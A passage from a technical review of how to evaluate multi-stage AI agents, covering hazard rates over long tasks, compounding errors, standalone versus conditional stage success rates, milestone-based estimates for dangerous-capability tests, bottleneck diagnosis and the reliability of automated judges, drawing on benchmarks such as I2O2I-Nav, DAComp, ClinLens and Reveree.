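*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem is general. In a standard model where tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or more. The failure rate within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and estimating the curve more precisely wouldn't show which.

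Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If it falls, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so the single task would have to be longer than two hours to be equally difficult. If it rises, the single task would have to be shorter than two hours. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

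Zhao applied this test to METR's data, and the main analyses showed no falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data release, pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising one. Results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five strong models that could be tested in the same way showed a rise, but none of the ten models did when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on.

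The result also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the task's difficulty, and a long task must behave like a short one that continues. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs, the test would show a rising hazard even if the hazard didn't change during a run. Zhao's single-author preprint undermines the claim that hazards fall, but its evidence that they rise is much weaker.

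Other evidence of worsening has similar problems. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and concludes that success falls faster than a constant failure rate implies. For Qwen3 30B, a constant rate predicts 33.0% success on long tasks, but the model achieved 22.2%. The average over all ten models doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it fell from 76.3% on short tasks to only 50.5% on long ones, while the same calculation would predict about 34%.

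The longer tasks may also have been harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments that control the steps and the history can separate a real change in the agent from a change in the mix of tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, and later turns were no harder than earlier ones. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Every run therefore stayed in the denominator at every turn, including runs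 with earlier errors.

Accuracy per turn still fell. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. Adding errors lowered it further. Larger models lost less accuracy as the text grew longer, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. These errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

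This is strong evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause more mistakes, because the researchers changed the history and kept the task the same. It is less clear how far the result applies to agents that act on real files or websites, where a mistake stays in the conversation and also changes the environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that experiments with artificial histories and no environment can't separate these two effects.

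Observations of working agents are harder to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and presents this as a rising hazard. But a hazard rate is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed, and the same study finds that agents rarely recover after their first error. If the averages include steps taken after that error, they would fall even if the chance of a first error at each step stayed constant.

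*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. It warns that task difficulty may explain part of such differences, because hard tasks produce both the first failure and the next one. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap in FeatureArc, where coding agents did much worse after a failed stage than after a passed one. But Wang and colleagues also examined those runs and found defects inherited from earlier stages in 72.9% of failed later stages.

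Conditional success rates largely leave out this kind of damage. A run that fails a stage isn't counted in later stages, so their rates don't include the effects its error would have had there. Only mistakes that a stage's test misses can still lower the later rates. An agent could therefore have high conditional rates at every stage and still be nearly useless after its first mistake.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) points out that a model that makes fewer mistakes can have a worse recovery rate if the mistakes it still makes are harder to recover from. To avoid this selection effect, the study inserts the same rejected action after the same four correct actions and gives each model the same number of remaining steps. So far the experiment covers only one type of error in one family of tasks.

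## Stage rates measured from prepared starts

An evaluator can avoid the selection problem by measuring each stage's success rate separately, from a prepared start. Every system then has the same starting points, and the evaluator decides how many attempts each stage gets.

Standalone tests can also yield success rates on later stages for systems that would rarely reach them in a full mission. Uni-NaVid, a navigation program that Shu and colleagues tested, never left the building in 200 standalone attempts, so in full missions it would almost never have started the second stage. Tested alone on object search, it succeeded in 7% of 200 attempts.

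Too few runs of the full missions reached the object search to settle how the two systems compare at that stage. In the same tests, with 200 standalone searches each, the fixed chain's navigation program found the object 76 times and the MODULAR-Agent found it 81 times, so their abilities at this stage do seem to be close.

The disadvantage of a prepared start is that it removes what the earlier stages would have left behind, such as a hidden bug in a file or a robot facing a wall. The chance of passing stage k from state x is s_k(x), where x includes the task and everything else the stage inherits. The standalone rate averages s_k(x) over the states that the evaluator prepared, while the conditional rate averages it over the states in which runs actually reach the stage. Runs that reach stage k tend to be on easier tasks, which raises the conditional rate, but they also carry errors from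 earlier stages, which lowers it, so either rate can be higher.

For example, suppose an agent passes stage two 80% of the time from a clean start, which is its standalone rate, and 30% of the time from a messy one. If half of the runs that pass stage one leave a mess, the conditional rate for stage two is 55%. If a developer then improves stage one so that 90% of the passing runs finish cleanly, but no more runs pass than before, the conditional rate rises to 75%. End-to-end success rises in proportion, but the standalone rate of each stage stays the same.

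### The same robot, alone and in full missions

I2O2I-Nav provides both kinds of rate for both systems. The standalone rates come from 200 episodes per stage and the conditional rates from the 174 full missions.

| Stage | Agent: standalone | Agent: conditional | Fixed chain: standalone | Fixed chain: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 45.5% | 45.4% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| Follow the outdoor route | 76.0% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 67.3% |
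| Enter the second building | 51.0% | 52.4% | 14.5% | 28.6% |
| Find the object | 40.5% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 20.0% |
| *Product* | 7.1% | 4.0% | 1.18% | 1.15% |

The agent's success rates in standalone tests and full missions differ by less than four percentage points at each of the first three stages. In object search, however, the rate falls by almost half in full missions. If the agent had searched as well in full missions as it did in standalone tests, about 13 of the 33 runs that reached the search would have succeeded, instead of 7.

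The evidence for a real drop is moderate. The standalone rate of 40.5% is just above the 95% interval for 7 successes in 33, which ends at 38%. The shortfall in complete missions is weaker evidence. The agent finished 7 missions, compared with about 12 predicted by the product of the standalone rates, and that difference could easily be chance.

The product of the fixed chain's standalone stage rates almost exactly matches its success rate in full missions, but only because two large differences cancel. The chain entered the second building about twice as often in full missions as in standalone tests, and it found the object about half as often. An evaluator who checked only the product would wrongly conclude that the standalone rates carry over to full missions.

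The drop in object search has several possible causes, not all of which involve errors from earlier stages. The agent's limits of 800 actions and 15 minutes apply to a whole episode, so a standalone search has the full allowance, while a search at the end of a full mission has only what the first three stages left. A standalone search also starts at an indoor point that the evaluators sampled, while a search in a full mission starts wherever the robot stopped after coming through the entrance. Searches may also be harder in full missions because the buildings may be larger. Shu and colleagues settled for 174 missions instead of 200 because some small indoor scenes, such as convenience stores, offered too few suitable ones.

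No earlier stage can affect the first stage's success rate, so comparing that rate across sets of episodes gives a rough check on how much the choice of episodes matters. The chain's program left the building in 29.0% of standalone attempts, 29.9% of full missions, and only 20.5% of the two-stage missions that continue outdoors. Different episodes, or chance, can evidently shift a rate by more than eight points.

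In those two-stage missions, the chain's standalone rates predict 21.5% success, but it achieved 14.0%. Most of this gap comes from the first stage, leaving the building, rather than from joining the two stages. Replacing the standalone rate for that stage with the observed 20.5% lowers the prediction to 15.2%.

Shu and colleagues treat the product of the standalone success rates as a reference that assumes the stages are independent, and warn that it neither predicts nor bounds success in the longer missions. To isolate the effect of the states a stage inherits from earlier ones, an evaluator would have to keep the missions, goals and limits the same and change only the start, for example by restarting the object search from positions robots had actually reached.

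### Correct inputs in software pipelines

In software, an evaluator can sometimes make this comparison on a single piece of work by replacing the inputs to each part after the agent has finished. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that build data pipelines. In each of the 30 implementation tasks, an agent receives a detailed specification and an empty code repository. It must write a network of database queries that clean raw tables, combine them and produce the tables that analysts use. Each query is a node in the network and may depend on several others.

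The *component score* tests each node with correct inputs from the evaluator and gives partial credit for the nodes that work. The *cascading failure score* follows the network in order and gives a node no credit if anything upstream of it is wrong. The *success rate* requires every node to be correct.

| System | Component score | Cascading failure score | Cascading as a share of component |
|---|---|---|---|
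| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 30.8 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 27.7 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54.2 | 23.6 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 22.3 | 45% |
| o3 | 35.6 | 15.1 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20.2 | 2.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3 | 1.3 | 9% |

The two scores rank the seven systems in the same order, but the gaps between systems differ greatly. GPT-5's component score is about four times that of Qwen3-8B, while its cascading score is more than 23 times as high. Weak systems lose a larger share of their credit under the cascading score because a node counts only if its whole chain of inputs is correct.

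GPT-5's fall from 62 to 31 shows how far errors spread through the pipeline, which matters to anyone who needs the final tables. It doesn't show how well each query handles imperfect data, or that GPT-5 writes worse queries when its inputs are bad, because the cascading rule gives even a good query zero if it is downstream of an error.

The main results give a full success rate only for another group of 50 tasks, in which agents modify an existing pipeline. GPT-5 leads with 20%, followed by Qwen3-Coder with 12%. The measure's name, SR@8, suggests that a task counts if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which would make these figures generous. GPT-5 had a cascading score of 38.8 on the same tasks, so even a score that penalises every upstream error can be well above the share of pipelines that are completely correct. Lei and colleagues report strict success on the engineering tasks inconsistently,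 as below 20% in the abstract and below 10% in the introduction.

Evaluators can also use correct inputs to find out how much a late stage could improve if the earlier ones made no mistakes. The last program in Le and Huynh's chain explains a security flaw in a piece of code, using the faulty line and the type of weakness that earlier programs identified. The researchers gave it 50 vulnerable functions to explain under four conditions: with the function alone, with a predicted line, with a predicted line and weakness type, and with the correct line and type. The correct line and type are "oracle" inputs, which the evaluator supplies and a working system wouldn't have. Two people rated the explanations without seeing the condition labels.

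| Rating | Function only | Predicted line | Predicted line and type | Correct line and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the code (1–5) | 2.27 | 3.42 | 3.51 | 4.43 |
| Consistency with the true weakness type (1–5) | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 3.70 |
| Correctness of the root cause (1–5) | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.86 |
| Usefulness of the repair (1–5) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| Share of explanations with an unsupported claim | 90% | 90% | 86% | 87% |

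Correct inputs clearly improved the first two ratings compared with a predicted line alone. The improvements in root cause and repair were small and weren't statistically significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. Better predictions from the earlier programs would help but wouldn't be enough, because the last stage introduced unsupported claims into 87% of explanations even when its inputs were correct.

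The gain in weakness type overstates the improvement, because the evaluator had supplied the correct type as part of the input. Any prepared start can give away part of the answer to the stage being tested, and the risk grows as the evaluator does more of the earlier work. The experiment also included only functions for which all four conditions had produced an output, so it left out cases where the earlier programs produced nothing usable.

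### Estimating rare success from milestones

Standalone rates are especially attractive when complete success is too rare to observe. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI agent could complete a harmful task, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure, and even a small chance can matter. Suppose such a task has three stages and an agent passes each 10% of the time, so it finishes one run in 1,000. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 trials of each stage, the evaluator would expect about ten passes per stage and could multiply the three rates to estimate the chance of complete success.

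Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this *milestone method* in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Milestones are stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator uses a human-written solution to put the agent in the state it would be in after completing the earlier milestones. The agent then attempts that milestone several times, and the evaluator multiplies the success rates across milestones. One task is to set up a Bitcoin wallet, which requires the agent to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address.

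The method makes the estimate much more precise. If S_k is the true rate at milestone k, P is the product of these rates, and each milestone gets N independent trials, then the variance of the estimate is

∏(S_k² + S_k(1 − S_k)/N) − P²,

compared with P(1 − P)/N for N complete runs. In the invented example, where P is 0.1%, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points with milestones and 0.32 without them. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that the milestone variance is never the larger of the two. The milestone method makes more trials in total, but each covers only part of the task.

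To test whether the method's estimates were accurate as well as precise, Højmark and colleagues compared them with actual success rates on ten tasks. The tasks involved computer commands, Python programs, logic and mathematics. In each task, every step depended on the one before, which should suit the method. Most of the tests used GPT-4o. The agent made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Where possible, the milestone attempts started from states that the agent's own successful runs had produced.

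The method worked well when a complete run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The true success rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task in ten. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven in ten, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

The method wrongly assumed that an agent can succeed only by passing all the milestones in order, although the multiplication was sound. An agent can fill in a crossword in many orders, and a programmer can often fix the bugs in a large codebase in different orders too. In one mathematics problem, the evaluators expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. An agent can also guess an intermediate answer, or work it out correctly without submitting it. Each of these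 routes raises the true success rate but not the milestone estimate. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with more complex tasks, because a fixed list of milestones covers a smaller share of the possible solutions.

In a safety evaluation, this error is more dangerous than an overestimate, because it makes an agent look less capable of a harmful task than it is.

The one exception under the strict grading shows how the choice of starting state can affect the estimate. Only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven left work of poor quality. The trials of the second milestone started from those seven states and gave an estimate that was too low. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, against an observed success rate of 1%. That observed rate is a single success in 100 runs, so the second estimate may not be as wrong as it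 seems. But the two starts gave very different estimates for the same agent and task, and a hundred trials from seven states don't measure how the agent would do from other states.

### What forty failures can rule out

In another task from Phuong and colleagues, "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made ten attempts at each of four milestones without help and failed all forty. Multiplying the observed rates would give a success rate of zero, but forty failures can't establish that success is impossible. Phuong and colleagues instead started by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the results. They reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete run succeeds.

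However, an agent in use may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the same forty failures can cover if the total chance of success must stay below 1%. The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Their calculation first finds which success rates are still plausible. If the true rates are p_1 to p_4, the chance of forty failures is

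[(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)(1 − p_4)]^10.

The analysis rules out any set of rates for which this chance is below 2.5%. Among the remaining sets, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when each rate is about 8.8%, which gives 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. In B attempts, such a streak can begin at B − 3 points, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overestimates the chance, and a computer-assisted proof shows that the actual chance stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts.

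If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record supports the 1% ceiling for only 10 attempts. An agent with these rates would almost certainly finish within 169 attempts. With one checkpoint after the second milestone, the researchers' counting method gives a limit of 20 attempts.

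In many software tasks, progress probably tends to survive failure. An agent that has installed a program or opened an account usually still has it after the next step goes wrong. This makes danger much harder to rule out. To support the claim that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task at least once in a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 trials with no successes if failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

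All these limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the milestone trials don't test. The agent must never be more likely to pass a milestone in actual use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. It must also be unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and Højmark and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that this holds for many tasks. The assumption can also fail if an agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if it works better from its own files than from someone else's.

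Even if the assumption holds on average, multiplying stage rates can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hidden condition, such as a weak password, is present in 10% of cases. The agent passes every milestone when it is present and none when it is absent. Separate trials in fresh cases would give a rate of 10% for each of two milestones. Multiplying those rates would give 1%, but the agent would complete the task 10% of the time.

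## Finding the stage where a system fails

A developer who wants to improve an agent usually starts by asking where it fails. There are several ways to find this from stage results, and they often point to different stages. The stage where the most runs fail may not have the lowest conditional success rate, and the mistake that ruined a run may have happened before either stage.

### Counting failures and estimating repairs

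In the four-stage missions of I2O2I-Nav, the MODULAR-Agent failed 167 of 174 runs. In 95 of those failures, it first failed at leaving the building, more than at the other three stages combined. But the final search for an object had the lowest conditional success rate. Shu and colleagues define the number of first failures at stage k as N_(k−1) − N_k, which gives the counts below.

| Stage | First failures | Conditional success rate | Share of runs past this stage that finish | End-to-end success if this stage never failed |
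|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 95 | 45.4% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Follow the outdoor route | 16 | 79.8% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Enter the second building | 30 | 52.4% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Find the object | 26 | 21.2% | 100% | 19.0% |

The last column assumes that the rates of the other stages stay the same. A perfect exit stage would raise success from 4% to about 9%, and a perfect search would raise it to 19%. Fixing the exit helps less because a run that leaves the building still has three stages to pass, and only 7 of the 79 runs that left went on to finish. At that rate, getting the 95 runs that failed to exit out of the building would add about 8 finished missions, compared with 26 from fixing the 26 runs that failed the search.

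As with smaller gains, the best single repair is at the stage with the lowest conditional rate, even if few runs fail there. But the value of each repair depends on which other stages have been repaired. For this agent, the exit stage is a poor choice for the first repair but the best one to repair after search. Perfecting it now would add about 5 points to the success rate, but perfecting it when search is already perfect would add 23 points, raising success from 19% to 42%.

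First-failure counts are also a poor way to compare systems. The fixed chain failed at the object search only 8 times, compared with 26 for the MODULAR-Agent, because fewer than a third as many of its runs reached that stage.

The assumption that other rates stay the same is weakest for repairs to early stages, because the rescued runs would probably be on harder missions and might have less time and fewer actions left. Without any assumption about the later rates, a perfect exit stage could leave success at 4%, if none of the rescued runs finished, or raise it to 59%, if all of them did.

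The estimate for the search stage is more reliable because it is the last stage. If fixing the search doesn't affect the earlier stages, all 33 runs that reach it would finish.

### What an early failure hides

Evaluators can also apply a sequence of checks to work an agent has already completed. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on analysing hospital records, including notes, heart traces and scans. An agent had to answer a question about a named patient and submit the tables and statistics behind its answer. The records often covered several clinical episodes, such as hospital admissions, intensive-care stays or single examinations, and the agent had to work out which episode each measurement belonged to.

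The failure analysis covers 1,010 runs, from ten systems that each attempted 101 tasks. The evaluator checked each submission for complete files, the right patient, the right episodes, the right time windows, a valid analysis and a correct answer, in that order.

| Check | Runs that passed all earlier checks | Runs that also passed this one | First failures | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
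| Complete files | 1,010 | 932 | 78 | 92.3% |
| Right patient | 932 | 899 | 33 | 96.5% |
| Right episodes | 899 | 59 | 840 | 6.6% |
| Right time windows | 59 | 57 | 2 | 96.6% |
| Valid analysis | 57 | 0 | 57 | 0% |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Episode selection was the first stage to fail in 83.2% of the runs, and Zhu and colleagues call it the largest observed bottleneck. In the errors they inspected, some agents linked one chest X-ray to several hospital admissions, and others compared heart scans that weren't consecutive. These mistakes change which patients and events an agent includes before it calculates any statistics.

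But the lowest conditional rate is at the analysis check, where all 57 remaining runs failed. If that rate held, perfect episode selection would still produce no valid result. However, 57 failures in 57 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, and the runs that got this far may not represent the rest. The results show that agents need to select episodes better, but we can't infer from them how many runs would then succeed.

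The two first failures on time windows are even less informative. Only 59 runs had passed the earlier checks, so most runs could not be counted as failing there first, however they handled dates and times. Zhu and colleagues separately examined submissions with correct answers but invalid work. Of these, 55 failed episode selection and 55 failed the time check. In the table, the 55 that failed episode selection appear only under episodes.

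Counting only the first failed check can miss separate later defects, but counting every failed check can record the same defect several times. An agent that selects the wrong examinations may then fail the checks on time windows, on combining different kinds of data and on the final analysis, all because of that one mistake. Replacing the agent's selection with a correct one and rerunning the later stages would show which of the later failures were separate defects.

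A statistical comparison gives some further reason to blame episode selection. Across 600 runs, Zhu and colleagues estimated how success changed with the difficulty of linking records to episodes, after adjusting for the system, the kind of task and the amount of data. The rate of fully valid results fell by about 20 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 30) for each standard deviation increase in difficulty. The corresponding estimates for patients and time windows were small and uncertain. But the comparison is exploratory and covers only 20 task designs, which may differ in other ways that affect difficulty.

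Although no run passed every check, 5.4% of the answers were correct. They all came from one task design, which asked for a label for a pattern in the records, and all 55 of those runs had failed at episode selection. The label may sometimes stay the same when an agent uses the wrong episodes, or the agents may have guessed it. In a control test, the two models behind the ten systems answered without seeing any patient data. Of the 32 tasks about hospital admissions, which include this design, one model got five right and the other got six. Neither got any of the other 94 right. At least some correct answers therefore require no analysis of the data.

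These results describe fairly weak systems on tasks chosen for their difficulty. The strongest system tested, GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex coding tool, answered 68 of 126 tasks correctly and produced fully valid work on 37. It was not among the ten systems in the failure analysis, so its main weakness may be at a different stage.

### Runs that skip a stage and still succeed

An evaluator can also mistake a stage that agents harmlessly skip for a bottleneck. *Reveree* tests agents on puzzles in which they must recover a hidden string from a program. It divides the work into eight stages, starting with identifying the file type and ending with submitting the string. The stages in between include understanding the program's algorithm and building a tool to solve the puzzle, but agents don't have to complete every stage.

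The benchmark therefore reports two measures of progress. *Stage coverage* is the share of the eight stages that a run reached, in any combination. *Progress depth* is the share it reached in an unbroken sequence from the start. In the paper's example, one run passes the first four stages and then stops, so both measures are 4/8. Another passes stages one and two, skips the next four and passes the last two. This run solved the puzzle, and its coverage is also 4/8, but its depth is only 2/8. A strict count of first failures would wrongly record it as failing at stage three.

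*Reveree* reports how often this matters for nine models on two sets of puzzles. The picoCTF set is easier than the NYU-CTF set.

| Puzzles and outcome | Mean stage coverage | Mean progress depth |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, solved | 65.0% | 16.0% |
| picoCTF, unsolved | 69.3% | 32.9% |
| NYU-CTF, solved | 71.0% | 38.7% |
| NYU-CTF, unsolved | 47.1% | 36.2% |

On the easier set, solved runs had about half the progress depth of unsolved ones. Only 6% of the solved runs reached stage two, in which the agent converts the program into readable instructions. A table of conditional rates would make stage two look like a severe bottleneck, although most successful runs solved the task without reaching it.

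Some agents may have found a shorter legitimate route, while others may have memorized the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 2 of the 27 hidden strings in the easier set (7.4%) from the puzzle descriptions alone.

When stages are optional, an evaluator can compare how often solved and unsolved runs reached each one. On the harder set, agents recognised the program's algorithm in 76% of solved runs and 46% of unsolved ones. At earlier stages, they understood the program's control flow equally often in both groups, and were more likely to have converted the program into readable instructions in unsolved runs. *Reveree* concludes that agents fail on the harder set mainly because they don't understand the details of the program. This is plausible, but some puzzles with hard-to-recognise algorithms may also be harder to solve for other reasons. And in about a quarter of the solved runs, the agent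 never showed that it had recognised the algorithm.

Another approach uses the last success in a failed run to locate the failure. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides security puzzles into subtasks and groups these into four phases. For each failed run, it finds the last subtask that earned any credit and assigns the failure to the next subtask's phase. If both subtasks belong to the same phase, the agent got stuck within it. If the next subtask belongs to a later phase, the agent failed to make the transition.

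When a run completes subtasks in order and then stops, the method of Guo and colleagues gives the same answer as finding the first failure. The two differ when a run skips a subtask. If a run earns credit for subtasks one, two and four out of five, its first failure is subtask three, but their method places the problem at subtask five. Their method is the better choice if subtask three was optional, and the worse one if skipping it made subtask five impossible.

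Their choice of which runs to diagnose also makes the bottleneck appear later. Each agent attempts each puzzle three times, and they diagnose only the highest-scoring attempt. The analysis therefore includes a failure only when all three attempts failed, and then only the one that earned the most credit. This is reasonable for the benchmark's purpose of finding the limit of what an agent can do, but a developer who wants to know where ordinary runs end would need all three attempts.

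### From the place of a failure to its cause

Reliably identifying the stage where a system fails doesn't explain why it fails there. In standalone tests of the exit stage, Shu and colleagues found one robot that reached the outdoors but never declared the stage complete before its time ran out. Another saw the outdoors through an opening and declared success while still inside. Both runs count as exit failures, but making the robot quicker to declare success would help with the first error and worsen the second. The researchers picked these examples by hand, along with the rest of a set of 31 cases, so they show that both errors occur but not how often. The researchers also warn that a failure at a later stage doesn't by itself show that the previous stage handed over badly.

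The recorded reason for stopping can also mislead. Half of the 852 failed runs in *Reveree* ended because the agent had spent its budget, and another quarter because it gave up. The researchers reran failed puzzles with looser limits to test whether agents needed more money and more persistence.

- Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle solved 14% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 10% of GPT-5's.
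- Instructions to persist solved 10% to 15% of the failures in which Codex had given up.
- Raising the limit on planning rounds from 30 to 50 solved one of nine GPT-5 failures.

The runs that still failed usually spent the larger allowance too, or reached another limit, so running out of money was mostly a symptom of some other problem. *Reveree* infers that the agents lacked the ability to solve these puzzles, which fits the results but depends on ruling out other explanations. Each group had only 9 to 47 failures. The original results also came from single attempts, and the agents might have solved some puzzles on a second attempt with the same limits, so the true benefit of looser limits could be even smaller.

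### Testing a suspected cause

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of a repair from the effect of trying again. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond End-to-End Success* with security agents in a closed test environment. In their main task, an agent must find a value, carry out a series of other steps and then use the value again. The task is meant to test whether agents can retain information over a long run.

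In the first 15 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value it had to remember in only 6, and it finished 5 of those. Its overall success rate of 5 in 15 is a misleading measure of its memory, because in nine of its ten failures it had nothing to remember. Shao and colleagues use the term *exposure* for reaching the point where an agent can first use the skill under test. They recommend reporting how many runs reach that point, along with the success rate of those runs.

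Their first attempt at a repair came too late in the task. They reminded agents of a value the agents had found earlier, but both agents got far enough to receive the message in only two of five pairs of runs. In those two pairs, both agents succeeded, with or without the reminder, so the experiment revealed almost nothing about memory. As in the hospital records, early failure kept the researchers from observing the stage they wanted to study.

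Reading the failed runs suggested a different problem. The agent kept trying to connect to one service when the information it needed was available through another. The researchers wrote a short message explaining which connection method each service used, without revealing the value or where to find it. They also wrote a placebo message of the same length with no useful information.

The main study used 92 versions of the task, each generated from a fixed random seed so it could be reproduced exactly. The agent attempted every version three times, once with the help, once with the placebo and once with no message. The researchers chose the messages, the order of the runs and the main analysis in advance. They later repeated the study on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same messages and task versions.

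| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with help | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Found the value, with placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Finished the task, with help | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Finished the task, with placebo | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Finished after finding the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

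For the older model, the help raised the share of runs that found the value by 30 percentage points. The two messages led to different results on 32 versions of the task, and the help did better on 29. If the content of the message made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a million. Technical faults removed five placebo runs, but the result holds whether those runs count as successes or failures.

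The comparison with the placebo may slightly overstate the benefit, because agents that received no message found the value 72% of the time, somewhat more often than those that received the placebo. Compared with no message, the help still raised that rate by about 23 points. This is strong evidence that choosing the wrong connection method caused many of the older model's failures.

The same help made the newer model less likely to find the value. The placebo did better on 19 of the 20 versions of the task where the results differed. The newer model nearly always found the value with the placebo, so the help could hardly improve that rate, but it is unknown why the help lowered it. The model also finished fewer tasks with the help than with the placebo (31% against 44%), though that difference could be chance.

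The main weakness had moved from finding the value to the later stages. The newer model finished only 36% of the runs in which it had found the value, and the experiment doesn't show why. An evaluator who relied on the earlier diagnosis would have tried to fix a stage that already worked and made it worse.

Shao and colleagues designed a separate task to compare how agents respond when the same action gives an unclear result twice. None of the 20 runs reached the second unclear result, because the agents switched to another method after the first. The overall success rate of 90% therefore gave no information about this behaviour.

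### How reliably judges identify a failure

Experiments like this take many runs. Testing one explanation on one model took 276. Evaluators therefore often ask people or language models to read a failed run and name what went wrong.

Evaluators can first check a simpler judgement, whether a run reached a given stage. *Reveree* uses fixed rules where an action leaves a clear trace and a language model to judge whether the agent understood something. One of the researchers, who has eight years of experience in the field, independently labelled 15 runs. The fixed rules matched all 60 of the researcher's labels, and the language model matched 53 of 60 (88%). Agreement was lowest, at 12 of 15, on whether the agent had worked out the conditions a correct solution must meet.

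The language model was too strict in six of the seven disagreements. Such errors affect progress depth more than stage coverage. Wrongly marking one stage as missed lowers coverage by an eighth, but it also ends the unbroken sequence used to measure depth, which can make a run appear to have failed several stages too early. The sample is small, and four of the disagreements came from a single run.

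Identifying why a run failed is harder than determining how far it got. Guo and colleagues ask several language models to read each failed run, choose one main type of failure and cite evidence for it from the record. The categories include a wrong hypothesis, too little exploration and the wrong choice of path. The judges' most common choice becomes the category, and the subtype is the one chosen most often by the judges who picked that category. Voting can remove one judge's mistakes, but it can't correct an error that most judges share. Shared errors are a greater risk here because the same eight models are both the judges and the agents under test, so they may have the same blind spots.

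Agreement between judges, or between a judge and an expert, doesn't establish that the step they named caused the failure. If a step caused a failure, the run would have been more likely to succeed had that step gone differently, but a record of the failed run shows only what did happen. Shao and colleagues formed an explanation by reading failed runs. It turned out to be right for one model, but they could establish this only by changing the suspected step and running the task again.

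## Other ways to combine stage results into one score

Teams usually want a single number to rank several systems or track one over time, although finding out why a system fails requires the results of each stage and often further experiments. A number that combines several results is called a *composite score*. Composite scores differ mainly in how much *compensation* they allow, meaning how far a high result on one part makes up for a low result on another.

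An evaluator who has the counts N_0 to N_K can calculate at least four alternatives to the stage average:

- The *geometric mean* of the conditional success rates is the K-th root of their product, (C_1 × … × C_K)^(1/K).
- The *lowest rate* is the conditional success rate of the weakest stage.
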